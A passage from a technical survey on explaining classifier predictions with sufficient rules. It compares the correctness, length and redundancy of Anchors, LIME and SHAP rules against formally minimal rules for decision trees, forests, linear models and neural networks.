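- Without the third, it covers 110 and 111, again with a precision of 1/2, so that condition stays as well.
- Without the first, it covers 011 and 111. Both are positive, so the first condition goes.

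A second pass can now delete the second condition, which leaves a rule with a precision of 3/4, and then the third, which leaves the empty rule with a precision of 5/8. The algorithm had put both conditions back only because the first condition was still in the rule.

Repeating the passes doesn't always help. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the positive inputs are 000, 001, 010, 100 and 111, the instance is again 111 and τ is 5/8. The full rule has a precision of 1. Deleting any one or two conditions lowers it to 1/2, but deleting all three gives 5/8. An algorithm that removes one condition at a time therefore stops immediately and keeps all three, although the empty rule would also meet the threshold.

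### How hard it is to find a short, precise rule

Arenas and colleagues proved that finding a minimal rule of this kind is NP-hard, even for a single decision tree. They also found exceptions, including monotonic trees.

Two papers from 2026, Koriche and Bounia's *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* and *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, summarise what is known about finding the shortest rule, and most of it is discouraging:

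- For neural networks, deciding whether a sufficiently precise rule of a given length exists is NP^PP-hard. Roughly, this means searching through possible rules and solving a hard counting problem for each one.
- Limiting the rule to *k* conditions doesn't help enough. The problem is W[2]-hard in *k*, even for monotonic neural networks and τ = 1, so the exponent in the running time probably has to grow with *k*. With 100 features there are already about 75 million ways to choose five.
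- Settling for a rule that is merely close to the shortest is also hard. For both neural networks and decision trees, it is NP-hard to guarantee a length within a factor of *d*^(1−α) of the shortest, where *d* is the number of features and α is any positive number. This guarantee would already be very weak, since a rule that includes every feature is at most *d* times too long.

These results concern the worst case, and an algorithm with a weaker guarantee can avoid them. Blanc and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for black-box models with yes/no features that succeeds for most instances rather than all. The length of its rules depends on the permitted error, the permitted failure rate and the average length of the model's smallest sufficient rules, but not on the total number of features. They point out that Anchors has no such guarantee. For some classifiers, the smallest sufficient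 rules have two conditions on average, but Anchors returns rules that include a fixed fraction of all the features.

Another solution is to measure how well a set of features determines the prediction on average over all instances, instead of for one instance. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when a feature is added. In the three-feature model that began with 000, 001, 010 and 011, for example, fixing the first feature lowers the precision for 111 from 5/8 to 1/4. But it raises the precision from 5/8 to 1 for the four inputs that start with 0, and from 3/8 to 3/4 for the three negative inputs, so the average over all eight rises from 0.53 to 0.81.

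Deleting one feature at a time therefore works for the averaged version. If the average is over a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs efficiently. Koriche and Bounia object that a dataset covers a negligible part of a large input space, so the chosen features may miss interactions that matter elsewhere. Their method handles the whole input space if the features are independent. Its running time grows moderately with the number of features but steeply with the number it may select.

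None of this gives a borrower a reliable rule for their own case. In the example, the first feature is a good choice for the model overall but a very bad one for instance 111.

### Anchors against provably precise rules

For a single decision tree, exact precision is easy to compute because every input ends at exactly one leaf. The number of inputs that satisfy a rule and reach a given leaf is the product of the number of values of each free feature that lead there. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a rule leaves two features free, with four values each. Of the 16 inputs the rule covers, 15 reach leaves with the instance's class (3, 3 and 9 at the three leaves), so the precision is 15/16.

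They used this to build rules by deletion and compared them with Anchors on up to 500 instances per dataset, using a 95% threshold for both methods. They ran Anchors once with the recorded training data and once with data sampled uniformly from the input space, which matches how they measured precision. The table gives the average number of conditions and exact precision for seven of the datasets.

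| Dataset | Deletion | Anchors, recorded data | Anchors, uniform data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.3 (98.6%) | 7.0 (76.8%) | 10.0 (93.7%) |
| Dermatology | 4.1 (99.7%) | 4.8 (32.9%) | 13.1 (87.2%) |
| Chess endgames | 4.0 (98.1%) | 7.9 (69.4%) | 3.6 (97.3%) |
| Letters | 8.0 (99.5%) | 13.2 (71.3%) | 13.7 (66.3%) |
| Soybean | 6.4 (99.8%) | 8.6 (33.6%) | 19.2 (75.0%) |
| Spam | 3.8 (96.5%) | 6.3 (63.3%) | 28.0 (65.3%) |
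| Texture | 5.4 (99.4%) | 16.5 (32.2%) | 17.5 (31.6%) |

The uniform data are the fairer test, and they made a large difference on some datasets but none on the texture data. On Adult, Anchors' precision rose from 76.8% to 93.7%, which suggests that most of its shortfall there came from the choice of distribution. With uniform data, Anchors reached an average precision of 95% only on the chess endgames, where its rules were also slightly shorter than those from deletion. On the other six datasets, its rules were longer and less precise than deletion's, so a rule can have too many conditions and still lack necessary ones.

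Deletion has a considerable advantage in this comparison because it can read the tree's structure, while Anchors can only query the tree for predictions. Deletion took about 0.01 seconds per rule, while Anchors took between one second and 14 minutes. Deletion can't be used without access to the tree's structure.

The theoretical problem with deletion hardly mattered here, since at least 99% of the rules it produced on every dataset were minimal at a threshold of 95%, and at least 96.4% were at a threshold of 90%. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) also found that such rules are often minimal in practice. For tree ensembles and binarized networks, where exact counting is too slow, *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) uses approximate counting or sampling and only requires that no single condition can be removed from a rule.

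Allowing exceptions shortens rules much more in some cases than in others. For spam, the average length fell from 7.5 conditions at 100% precision to 3.8 at a threshold of 95% and 2.4 at 90%. For letters, it fell only from 8.2 to 7.8. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) instead fixed the rule size at five and chose rules to minimise errors on samples for 25 benchmarks. The error was below 20% on 20 of them but below 10% on only nine, so even an optimised short rule often has quite a few exceptions.

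### How much a rule over-specifies

The simplest measure of excess is the number of removable conditions. If *S* is a sufficient rule and *M* is a minimal sufficient rule contained in it, the excess is |*S*| − |*M*| conditions, or (|*S*| − |*M*|)/|*S*| as a share of the conditions in *S*.

This number depends on which minimal rule one compares with. For example, the rule for the lender's applicant might include five facts: he or she owns a house, has a steady job, has no debts, has lived at the same address for ten years and is 40 years old. Deletion could reduce the rule to "owns a house", for an excess of four conditions (80%), or to the job, debts and address, for an excess of two (40%). Comparing with the smallest sufficient rule inside *S* removes the ambiguity, but that rule is harder to compute.

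Counting the conditions that can each be removed alone takes less computation, but the count can be too high or too low. It is five for the applicant's rule, which is too high because at least one condition has to stay. It is zero for the full rule in the example from Arenas and colleagues, although all three conditions can be removed together.

The other natural measure is lost coverage, 1 − cov(*S*)/cov(*M*), the share of *M*'s inputs that the longer rule excludes. Under a uniform distribution, each yes/no condition halves the coverage, so *n* unneeded conditions lose 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of it. For the bear, "hair, milk and a backbone" covers an eighth of the input space and "milk" covers half, so the two extra conditions exclude 75% of the inputs that "milk" covers.

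Coverage reflects how restrictive each condition is, unlike a count of conditions. The Zoo data contain about a hundred animal names, so an unneeded condition on the name excludes about 99% of the inputs, as much as six or seven unneeded yes/no conditions. Coverage is also lower when a condition is necessary but too narrow. The published rule for the pit viper requires "legs = 0" where "not six legs" would be enough. The rule has no excess conditions, but with six equally likely leg counts it covers only a fifth of the inputs it could.

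Like precision, coverage depends on the distribution. Every real animal that gives milk has a backbone, so the backbone condition in the bear's rule does not reduce its coverage among real animals. The condition is still redundant.

Neither measure of excess applies directly to a rule that fails, because such a rule contains no sufficient rule to compare with. For decision trees, Izza and colleagues instead reported the share of a rule's features that the tree doesn't test on the instance's path to its leaf. With recorded data, this share ranged from 27% of the features in Anchors' rules (Adult) to 81% (texture). The measure is convenient, but it probably overstates the irrelevant conditions somewhat, because a feature off the path can be relevant. For example, a tree might predict 1 if the first feature is 1, and otherwise test the second feature and predict 1 if that is 1. For the instance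 (1, 1), the path tests only the first feature, but "the second feature is 1" is also a sufficient rule.

A condition on a feature that the model ignores everywhere is clearly irrelevant. *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of Anchors for text, reports that the word "indie" appeared in four anchors for a model that doesn't depend on it. The paper attributes this to shortcuts in the default program's search, since an exhaustive version provably never includes such a word.

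### Sufficiency and consistency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures for explanation methods in general. Local sufficiency is the probability that an input gets the same prediction as the instance being explained, given that the instance's explanation applies to it. For Anchors, this is precision. Consistency is the same probability among only those inputs for which the method gives the same explanation. For example, if the explanation for labelling a photograph "savannah" is "contains a zebra", consistency is calculated over the photographs that get this explanation, and sufficiency over all photographs with a zebra, including one whose explanation is "contains a baobab tree". Both measures use the distribution of inputs expected in practice rather than the whole input space.

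The two can differ noticeably for the same rule. Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors on one person in the Adult data, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Records given this rule as their explanation | 2,364 | 53 |
| … with the same prediction | 2,364 | 53 |
| Records that satisfy the rule | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| … with the same prediction | 7,049 | 1,655 |

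Both rules have a consistency of 1, but 389 records that satisfy the looser rule and 35 that satisfy the stricter one get a different prediction, so their sufficiency is 0.95 and 0.98 respectively. Both rules are optimistic, and their counterexamples are census records rather than invented combinations. The stricter rule's sufficiency is three percentage points higher, but it covers 77% fewer records. One of its conditions concerns the record's statistical weight in the survey, which is an odd basis for predicting income.

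By definition, neither consistency nor sufficiency penalises irrelevant conditions. An explanation of a film review that highlights every word scores perfectly on both, because it applies only to reviews with the same words. In an experiment on film reviews, however, Dasgupta and colleagues estimated both at 0 for such explanations, against 0.54 and 0.61 for Anchors. Their estimator compares each review with others to which the same explanation applies, and gives a score of zero if there are none. Extremely over-specified explanations therefore score badly only because the sample contains no other reviews to test them on. The same effect can make a good method look worse than it is. When a decision tree with 2,048 leaves served as its own explanation, the true value was 1, but the estimate reached 0.9 only with 4,300 records.

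SHAP has the same difficulty. Its scores and a fixed average add up to the model's output, so two inputs with identical scores must get the same prediction, which makes its consistency perfect. But almost no two people in the Adult data had identical scores, so the estimated consistency was 0.02. Rounding the scores to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95. Dasgupta and colleagues don't assess SHAP's sufficiency, because a list of scores doesn't specify which other inputs it applies to.

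## What the tests found about LIME, SHAP and Anchors

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues checked rules from LIME and Anchors on five datasets, and Ignatiev added SHAP in his 2020 overview. For each dataset, they trained boosted trees, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class, on a random 80% of the records. They explained the prediction for every unique record, including the training records, and checked each rule against the whole input space.

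### How many rules failed

| Dataset (unique records) | Method | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (5,579) | LIME | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| | SHAP | 70.7% | 10.2% | 19.1% |
| | Anchors | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Lending Club (4,414) | LIME | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
| | SHAP | 17.0% | 2.5% | 80.5% |
| | Anchors | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism (3,696) | LIME | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
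| | SHAP | 85.9% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| | Anchors | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| COMPAS (778) | LIME | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
| | SHAP | 60.4% | 27.8% | 11.8% |
| | Anchors | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| German credit (1,000) | LIME | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |
| | SHAP | 63.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% |
| | Anchors | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Most rules from all three methods were optimistic, except on the Lending Club loans. Outside that dataset, the highest share of realistic rules was 30.8%, from LIME on the Adult dataset. On the German credit data, two of the 3,000 rules were realistic.

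SHAP had the lowest share of optimistic explanations on three datasets, LIME on Adult, and Anchors on Lending Club. Ignatiev and colleagues found these results surprising because Anchors was meant to improve on LIME.

Ignatiev and colleagues write in their introduction that, for two datasets, Anchors' explanations fail to apply "in more than 99% of the cases". The cases they count are rules. On the recidivism data, 99.4% of Anchors' rules had at least one counterexample somewhere in the input space, but this doesn't mean that the rules gave the wrong answer for 99.4% of inputs. In the counting study described earlier, Anchors' rules for the same data had an average precision of about 75%, although the model was of a different kind.

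### Irrelevant conditions in the rules that held

The pessimistic shares look small, especially for Anchors, where they never exceed 1.7%. But only a sufficient rule can be pessimistic, and most rules had already failed. Dividing each pessimistic share by the share of rules that held gives a very different picture:

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20% | 35% | 8% |
| Lending Club | 0.5% | 3% | 0% |
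| Recidivism | 78% | 56% | about 67% |
| COMPAS | 73% | 70% | 11% |
| German credit | 99% | 100% | 67% |

On the German credit data, SHAP had by far the lowest share of optimistic explanations, but all 370 of its sufficient rules contained at least one unnecessary condition. So did 146 of LIME's 147 sufficient rules.

The high figures for Anchors are weaker evidence, because they come from about 22 rules for recidivism and three for German credit. At least one of those three was trivial, since it used all 21 of the borrower's feature values as conditions, while no minimal rule for that dataset had more than 15. On Adult, where more than 1,000 of Anchors' rules held, only about one in twelve had an unneeded condition.

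### The length of the rules

Anchors determines how many conditions to include, while LIME was given the length of a known minimal rule for the same record. So whenever LIME's rule failed, it contained the wrong features, because a sufficient rule of the same length existed.

The table shows the average number of conditions, with the datasets in order of the gap between Anchors' rules and the smallest sufficient ones.

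| Dataset | LIME | Anchors | Smallest sufficient rule | Anchors' rules that were optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.0% |
| Adult | 4.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 80.5% |
| COMPAS | 4.4 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 84.4% |
| Recidivism | 6.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 99.4% |
| German credit | 9.0 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 99.7% |

The wider the gap, the more of Anchors' rules failed. Any rule shorter than the smallest sufficient rule for a prediction must be optimistic, whichever features it includes. Averages can't show how often this happened, but for recidivism the smallest sufficient rules all had at least four conditions, so every Anchors rule with two or three was bound to fail. For German credit the minimum was three.

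Anchors produces short rules by design, because it favours coverage once a rule reaches the precision threshold. Many of its failures therefore reflect a different trade-off between length and exceptions rather than a poor choice of features.

Differences in explanation length also make the methods harder to compare. On the German data, LIME's explanations had about four times as many conditions as those from Anchors, so LIME's lower optimistic share (85.3% against 99.7%) doesn't show that its conditions were better. On the Lending Club data, the two methods used almost the same number of conditions, and Anchors failed far less often.

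The rule length set for LIME also affected how many of its rules were pessimistic. The lender's model from earlier approves anyone who owns a house, or who has a steady job, no debts and ten years at the same address. The applicant meets all four conditions. If each condition holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others, SHAP gives the house a score of about 0.27 and each of the other three about 0.06. LIME's scores would probably have a similar order. If XPlainer happened to find the minimal rule about the job, debts and address, a tester would keep LIME's top three features, which would be the house and two of the others. This rule is sufficient but pessimistic. Keeping only one feature would have given "owns a house", which is realistic.

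If Ignatiev and colleagues had instead given LIME's rules the length of the smallest sufficient rule, none could have been pessimistic, because a sufficient rule of that length contains no irrelevant conditions. Some of the pessimistic rules would have become realistic and others optimistic. LIME's pessimistic shares therefore partly reflect how much longer XPlainer's minimal rules were than the smallest sufficient ones.

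Ignatiev doesn't explain how he set the length of SHAP's rules, but he most likely used the same procedure as for LIME. He can't have used the same length for every dataset. On the German dataset, 37% of SHAP's rules held, whereas almost all would have been optimistic with only one or two conditions. On Lending Club, 80.5% of the rules were realistic. Few could have been with three or more conditions, because minimal rules for those loans have 1.4 conditions on average.

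### Why the Lending Club loans differ

Ignatiev and colleagues don't explain why the results for this dataset were so much better. The likely reason is that its predictions need few conditions. The average is 1.4 conditions, which is possible only if more than half of the loans have a sufficient rule with a single condition, so one of the nine features is often enough to determine the prediction.

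This is consistent with how Anchors searches. It tries single conditions first. If one feature decides the prediction, all inputs sampled under a condition on that feature get the same prediction, and the search can stop with a sufficient rule. When a prediction depends on six features, a rule with two or three of them may reach an estimated precision of 0.95, and the search then stops before finding the rest.

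LIME still failed on 24% of the loans and SHAP on 17%. When one condition is enough, LIME only has to rank the right feature first, but the feature with the most influence on the score doesn't always guarantee the prediction.

The good results for lending may therefore be due more to the model than to the methods. A tester who used only this dataset would have concluded that Anchors' rules are nearly always sufficient.

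### Reading scores as rules

This test is easier to justify for Anchors than for LIME or SHAP, because an anchor comes with a claim about other inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues described an anchor as a rule for which "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". Marques-Silva argues that if this is true, the rule must be sufficient, which a solver can check. This argument is a little unfair, because Ribeiro and colleagues also say that an anchor holds "locally", and their threshold of 0.95 explicitly allows exceptions.

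SHAP's scores don't state rules, which is the basis of the earlier objection to reading them as rules. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also points out that SHAP has only one explanation for each instance, while Anchors may have several. This matters when a tester turns scores into a rule, because a prediction can have dozens of minimal rules. The highest-scoring features may come from several of these rules without including every feature that any one of them needs.

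The result also depends on how the tester treats negative scores. Marques-Silva gives an example with four yes/no features. The model predicts 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of the first three features are 1. In the instance being explained, all four features are 1, so the model predicts 0. The only minimal rule for this prediction is that features 1, 2 and 3 are all 1, so feature 4 is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley values are about −0.12 for each of the first three features and 0.17 for the fourth.

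Marques-Silva takes this as evidence that Shapley values mislead, since feature 4 is irrelevant but has the largest absolute score. A tester who keeps the three features with the largest absolute scores gets feature 4 and two of the others, and the resulting rule fails. For example, if features 1, 2 and 4 are 1 but feature 3 is 0, the model predicts 1.

But feature 4 has a positive score because it pushes the output towards 1, away from the prediction. A tester who keeps only the features that push towards 0 gets the minimal rule. The same scores can therefore produce an optimistic rule or a realistic one, and Ignatiev doesn't specify in his overview how he ranked the features for SHAP.

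The main reply to the objection is that people do turn scores into rules. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) deliberately extracts rules from feature scores and combines the results of different methods. Ignatiev adds that an explanation valid only near one instance may be of little use to someone making a decision. The results for LIME and SHAP are best treated as a test of turning scores into rules, and they don't show that the scores themselves are wrong.

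Ignatiev also conjectures that failures of this kind are intrinsic to methods that treat the model as a black box. On the Lending Club data, such a method very often found sufficient rules, although sampling can't confirm which rules are sufficient.

Marques-Silva concedes that critics could also object to the test treating every input as possible, and notes that results are less negative on average when testers exclude some inputs.

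### Linear classifiers

*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) compared Anchors and SHAP with minimal rules for naive Bayes classifiers, a much simpler kind of model. A naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent within each class, so each feature value adds a fixed amount to the score, and we can check whether a rule's conditions are sufficient for the prediction by adding these amounts.

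In one example, a classifier predicts whether radio listeners are young or old from whether they like each of four stations. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4, and the prediction is "young". The listener's answers for stations 1 to 4 contribute 6.43, 5.90, 0.00 and 2.49 respectively towards securing this prediction. A rule is sufficient if the contributions of the answers it fixes total more than 12.26. The rule "likes station 1, doesn't like station 2" is sufficient because its total is 12.33, and any rule that leaves out either of these answers is insufficient.

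For each instance in the Adult data and a dataset of spam emails where it was feasible, Marques-Silva and colleagues listed all the minimal rules and counted how often each feature appeared in them. They then compared the features in an Anchors rule with the same number of most common features, and SHAP's five highest-scoring features with the five most common. They did not test Anchors' rules in the way described above, although they could have.

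Both methods' explanations usually overlapped well with the common features, but in more than 2,000 instances Anchors' rule included none of them. Marques-Silva and colleagues suggest that Anchors may be using less influential features in these cases, which would make its explanations less trustworthy.

However, this measure can give the best possible rule a score of zero. Suppose a lender uses a points system in which a rule is sufficient if its conditions contribute more than 5 points. Owning a house contributes 10 points, and four other facts contribute 3 each. The seven minimal rules are "owns a house" and the six pairs of other facts. The house appears in one of these rules, and each of the other facts appears in three. If Anchors returned "owns a house", the overlap would be zero, even though this is the smallest sufficient rule and uses the most influential feature.

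Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is heuristic. The 2,000 instances may include many optimistic rules, but the overlap alone can't show this.

The heuristic methods' disadvantage is clearer in running time. On average, Anchors took 1.55 seconds per explanation and SHAP took 99.58 seconds, while the exact method never needed more than a few tens of microseconds to find a minimal rule. Speed is therefore no reason to prefer a heuristic for a linear model whose weights are available.

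In 2026, *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* compared Anchors with smallest sufficient rules for linear models that can decline to classify an input. It treated declining as a third class to make the comparison possible. It measured only computing time and rule length, because the two exact methods it tested produce rules that are sufficient by construction. It therefore doesn't add to the evidence on how often Anchors' rules fail, and a shorter rule from Anchors wouldn't necessarily be better.

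### Anchors that contradict each other

Two rules can sometimes reveal a failure without any access to the model. The Anchors rule for the pit viper was "no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins, therefore reptile". Suppose the explanation for a sparrow is "feathers and no milk, therefore bird". The sparrow satisfies both rules, but the model can give it only one class, so at least one of the rules must be optimistic. (In the toy model it is the pit viper's.)

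Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) report in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* that Anchors doesn't prevent what they call negative overlap, where a possible input satisfies two rules with different predictions. A solver finds these pairs of rules by searching for such an input. If the rules only fix features at exact values and every input is possible, two rules with different predictions overlap unless they require different values of the same feature.

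This test works for any classifier, including one too large for a solver. But it can't identify which of the two rules is wrong, and it misses optimistic rules that don't overlap with a rule for another class. It therefore can't produce percentages like those for the boosted trees.

### Neural networks

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* tested Anchors and SIS on neural networks in 2025. Both methods use sampling to look for a sufficient set of features. The test used 100 images from each of three datasets: handwritten digits, small colour photographs of objects, and traffic signs. The network for digits had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons. The other two were small convolutional networks, a type designed for images.

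| | Digits | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors: sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS: sufficient | 22% | 0% | 6% |
| Anchors: average time | 0.56 s | 1.17 s | 0.14 s |
| SIS: average time | 323 s | 554 s | 95 s |
| Exact method: average time | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |

The exact method's explanations are sufficient by construction, but producing one for a traffic sign took almost three hours, compared with a fraction of a second for Anchors.

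The new method saves time by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network. For each class, the smaller network gives a range of scores that is certain to contain the original network's score. If the predicted class's lowest score is above every other class's highest, the explanation is sufficient for the original network too. If the ranges overlap, the program looks for a counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the counterexample doesn't change the original network's prediction, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

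A simplified example has three inputs and two classes, and the explanation fixes only the third input. In the merged network, the predicted class can score between 17 and 59 and the other class between 4 and 28. These ranges overlap, so the result is unclear. After the program splits off one neuron, the ranges are 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which no longer overlap, so the explanation is proven sufficient. This approach took 41% less time on digits, 36% less on photographs and 56% less on traffic signs than running every check on the original network.

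The test was much less demanding than the one for boosted trees, because no pixel outside the explanation could change by more than 0.01, or 0.001 for the photographs. On a scale from black at 0 to white at 1, nobody would notice such a change. An explanation that fails under these conditions also fails over the whole input space, so a test of every possible image couldn't have found more sufficient explanations. (The shares could be somewhat too low for another reason. A verifier that works with ranges sometimes can't settle a case, and the explanation may then count as insufficient.)

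However, the results also depend on how fragile the networks are. A counterexample here is a specific combination of tiny changes to many pixels that alters the prediction, and random sampling is very unlikely to produce one. If no change of this size could alter a prediction, even an explanation without any pixels would pass. The limit on pixel changes was lower for photographs because that network was "not very robust", and Anchors still had its worst result there. The difference between 25% for digits and 3% for photographs may therefore be due more to the networks than to Anchors.

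The traffic-sign data also mark where the sign is in each image, so the explanations could be compared without relying on sufficiency. On average, 93.33% of the pixels in the exact explanations were inside the marked area, compared with 60.36% for Anchors.

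## Explanations that never fail but contain irrelevant conditions

LIME, SHAP and Anchors can produce rules with either fault, because none of them proves that its conditions guarantee the prediction. Other methods produce rules that guarantee the prediction but may include unnecessary conditions, so these rules can be pessimistic but never optimistic. The simplest of these methods is to read off the path an input takes through a decision tree.

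### The path through a decision tree

The conditions along the instance's path to its leaf form a rule. Any input that satisfies the rule takes the same branch as the instance at every node, so it reaches the same leaf and gets the same class. The rule is therefore sufficient.

It may not be minimal, however. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give an example from a textbook, a tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a message. It has four paths:

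| Length | Thread | Author | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | not tested | not tested | Skips |
| Short | New | not tested | Reads |
| Short | Follow-up | Known | Reads |
| Short | Follow-up | Unknown | Skips |

For a short follow-up from a known author, the tree's path gives the rule "short, follow-up, known author". The follow-up condition is unnecessary because the tree also predicts "reads" for a short message from a known author in a new thread. The other two conditions are necessary because the tree predicts "skips" for long messages and for short follow-ups from unknown authors. The minimal rule is therefore "short, known author".

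The thread condition is on this path only because the tree tests the thread before the author. The tree needs that test for other messages, because a short message from an unknown author gets "reads" in a new thread and "skips" in an old one. So a tree in which every test is needed can still have paths with unnecessary conditions.

A path can test every feature when one is enough. Suppose a machine should stop if any of its 20 sensors detects a fault. A correct tree has to test the sensors one after another, so if only the last one detects a fault, the path has 20 conditions, although that sensor's reading alone justifies stopping. Izza and colleagues prove that this happens for any number of features and any testing order, so even the smallest correct tree has such a path.

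### How common redundant paths are

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev write in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (2022) that unnecessarily long explanations are often observed "in more than 80% of the paths" of decision trees, citing experiments from *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020). But the averages in the longer 2022 study are much lower.

For that study, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. One, Interpretable AI (IAI), is designed to produce trees that people can understand, and the researchers limited its trees to a depth of six. The other, Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), is older and produced deeper trees on average. They counted a path as redundant if at least one of its features was unnecessary. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's were redundant. The share exceeded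 85% only for some trees.

These are some of the results for IAI:

| Dataset | Paths | Redundant paths | Input space they cover | Unnecessary features in a redundant path (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | 22 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| Chess endgames | 25 | 80% | 75% | 33% |
| Mushrooms | 20 | 80% | 44% | 24% |
| Lending | 23 | 73% | 80% | 25% |
| German credit | 13 | 38% | 10% | 29% |
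| Adult | 42 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| COMPAS | 39 | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| Letters | 64 | 1% | 0% | 20% |

Of the 30 datasets in the published table, only car evaluation is above 80%. The letters dataset is at the other extreme, probably because it has 26 classes. A condition is unnecessary only if dropping it never lets in an input with a different class, which is less likely when neighbouring leaves usually have different classes.

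Trees from programs that search for the best possible small tree have the same problem. In published examples from two such programs, OSDT and GOSDT, 55% to 75% of the paths contained irrelevant conditions. One tree for tic-tac-toe positions has a path that tests five squares, although two of them are enough to guarantee the prediction.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. This seems too strong for shallow trees. If a path tests six features and a quarter of them are unnecessary, a reader has to consider only one or two extra features. The conclusion is more convincing for deep trees. In ITI's tree for a thyroid dataset, one path has 40 tests, but the minimal rules it contains have only five or six features. (This comparison somewhat exaggerates the excess. The dataset has 21 features, so the path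 must test some of them more than once, and the 40 counts every test separately.)

The unnecessary conditions are also easy to remove. For each path that ends in a different class, a program lists the features on which that path contradicts the instance's path. The rule has to keep at least one feature from every list. In the message example, the path for long messages contradicts the instance's path only on length, and the path for unknown authors only on the author, so the rule keeps those two features and drops the thread. Checking a whole tree for redundant paths took an average of 0.06 seconds for IAI and 0.29 seconds for ITI, while training with IAI took an average of 70 seconds per dataset.

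### Rules that most trees in a forest guarantee

Removing conditions is much harder for a random forest, because each sufficiency check has to consider all the trees together. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* proposes a cheaper test, which considers each tree separately. For a forest with trees *T*₁, …, *Tₘ* and two classes, a rule on the features *S* passes if

$$\Big|\big\{k : \forall z\ \big[z_S = x_S \rightarrow T_k(z) = f(x)\big]\big\}\Big| > \frac{m}{2}.$$

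A rule passes if it guarantees the prediction in more than half of the trees, each considered on its own. The forest must then make the same prediction, because those trees always outvote the others. A rule that passes but would stop passing if any one of its conditions were removed is a "majoritary reason", or majority rule for short.

Checking a rule against one tree is fast, and adding a condition never reduces the number of trees that guarantee the prediction. The deletion algorithm can therefore check whether a majority of trees guarantee the prediction instead of calling the solver, and it finds a majority rule in polynomial time.

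The test is stricter than sufficiency. A sufficient rule needs a majority of votes for every input it covers, but the majority can consist of different trees for different inputs. A majority rule needs the same trees to agree every time. Suppose a forest has three trees:

- The first approves applicants with a steady job.
- The second approves applicants who own a car.
- The third approves applicants who don't own a car.

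The second and third trees always cancel each other out, so the forest approves exactly those applicants who have a steady job. For an applicant with a steady job and a car, the minimal sufficient rule is "steady job". But this rule guarantees approval by only one tree, so it fails the majority test. The only majority rule is "steady job, owns a car", even though owning a car never affects the forest's prediction.

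In the experiments, majority rules took less time to compute than minimal sufficient rules and were generally shorter, even though they can contain irrelevant conditions. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *PyXAI*, describe the lengths as close in practice. A majority rule can be the shorter of the two because a minimal rule isn't necessarily short. For the lender's applicant from earlier, "owns a house, aged 40" has an unnecessary condition but is still shorter than the minimal rule "steady job, no debts, ten years at the same address". A majority rule can't be shorter than the smallest sufficient rule, but finding the smallest one is often too slow for a forest.

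With more computing time, a program can look for the shortest majority rule. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* uses a solver that improves its answer until it finishes or someone stops it. Its rules were typically much shorter than all the other kinds of sufficient rule in the comparison. The larger increase in length comes from a cruder shortcut called a direct reason, which collects conditions from the instance's paths through the trees. Audemard and colleagues say direct reasons are the easiest to compute but often very redundant.

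These shortcuts aren't always necessary. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) converts whole forests into logical formulas, which a program can use to list the minimal rules. This worked for forests of at least 50 trees on 12 of the 19 datasets tested.

### When a check runs out of time

Solver-based methods can also limit the time for each check, which makes them faster but can leave the rule longer. If the solver runs out of time, the deletion algorithm can keep the condition and move on, as in the example from De Palma and colleagues. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev note that the rule stays sufficient at every step of the algorithm. This holds even when some checks time out, because keeping a condition can't make a rule fail.

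The extra length has a simple upper limit. A condition that the algorithm put back because of a counterexample stays necessary, so only the conditions whose checks timed out can be unnecessary. If the final rule *S* has |*S*| conditions and *u* of them are undecided, any minimal rule *M* inside it satisfies

$$|S| - u \leq |M| \leq |S|.$$

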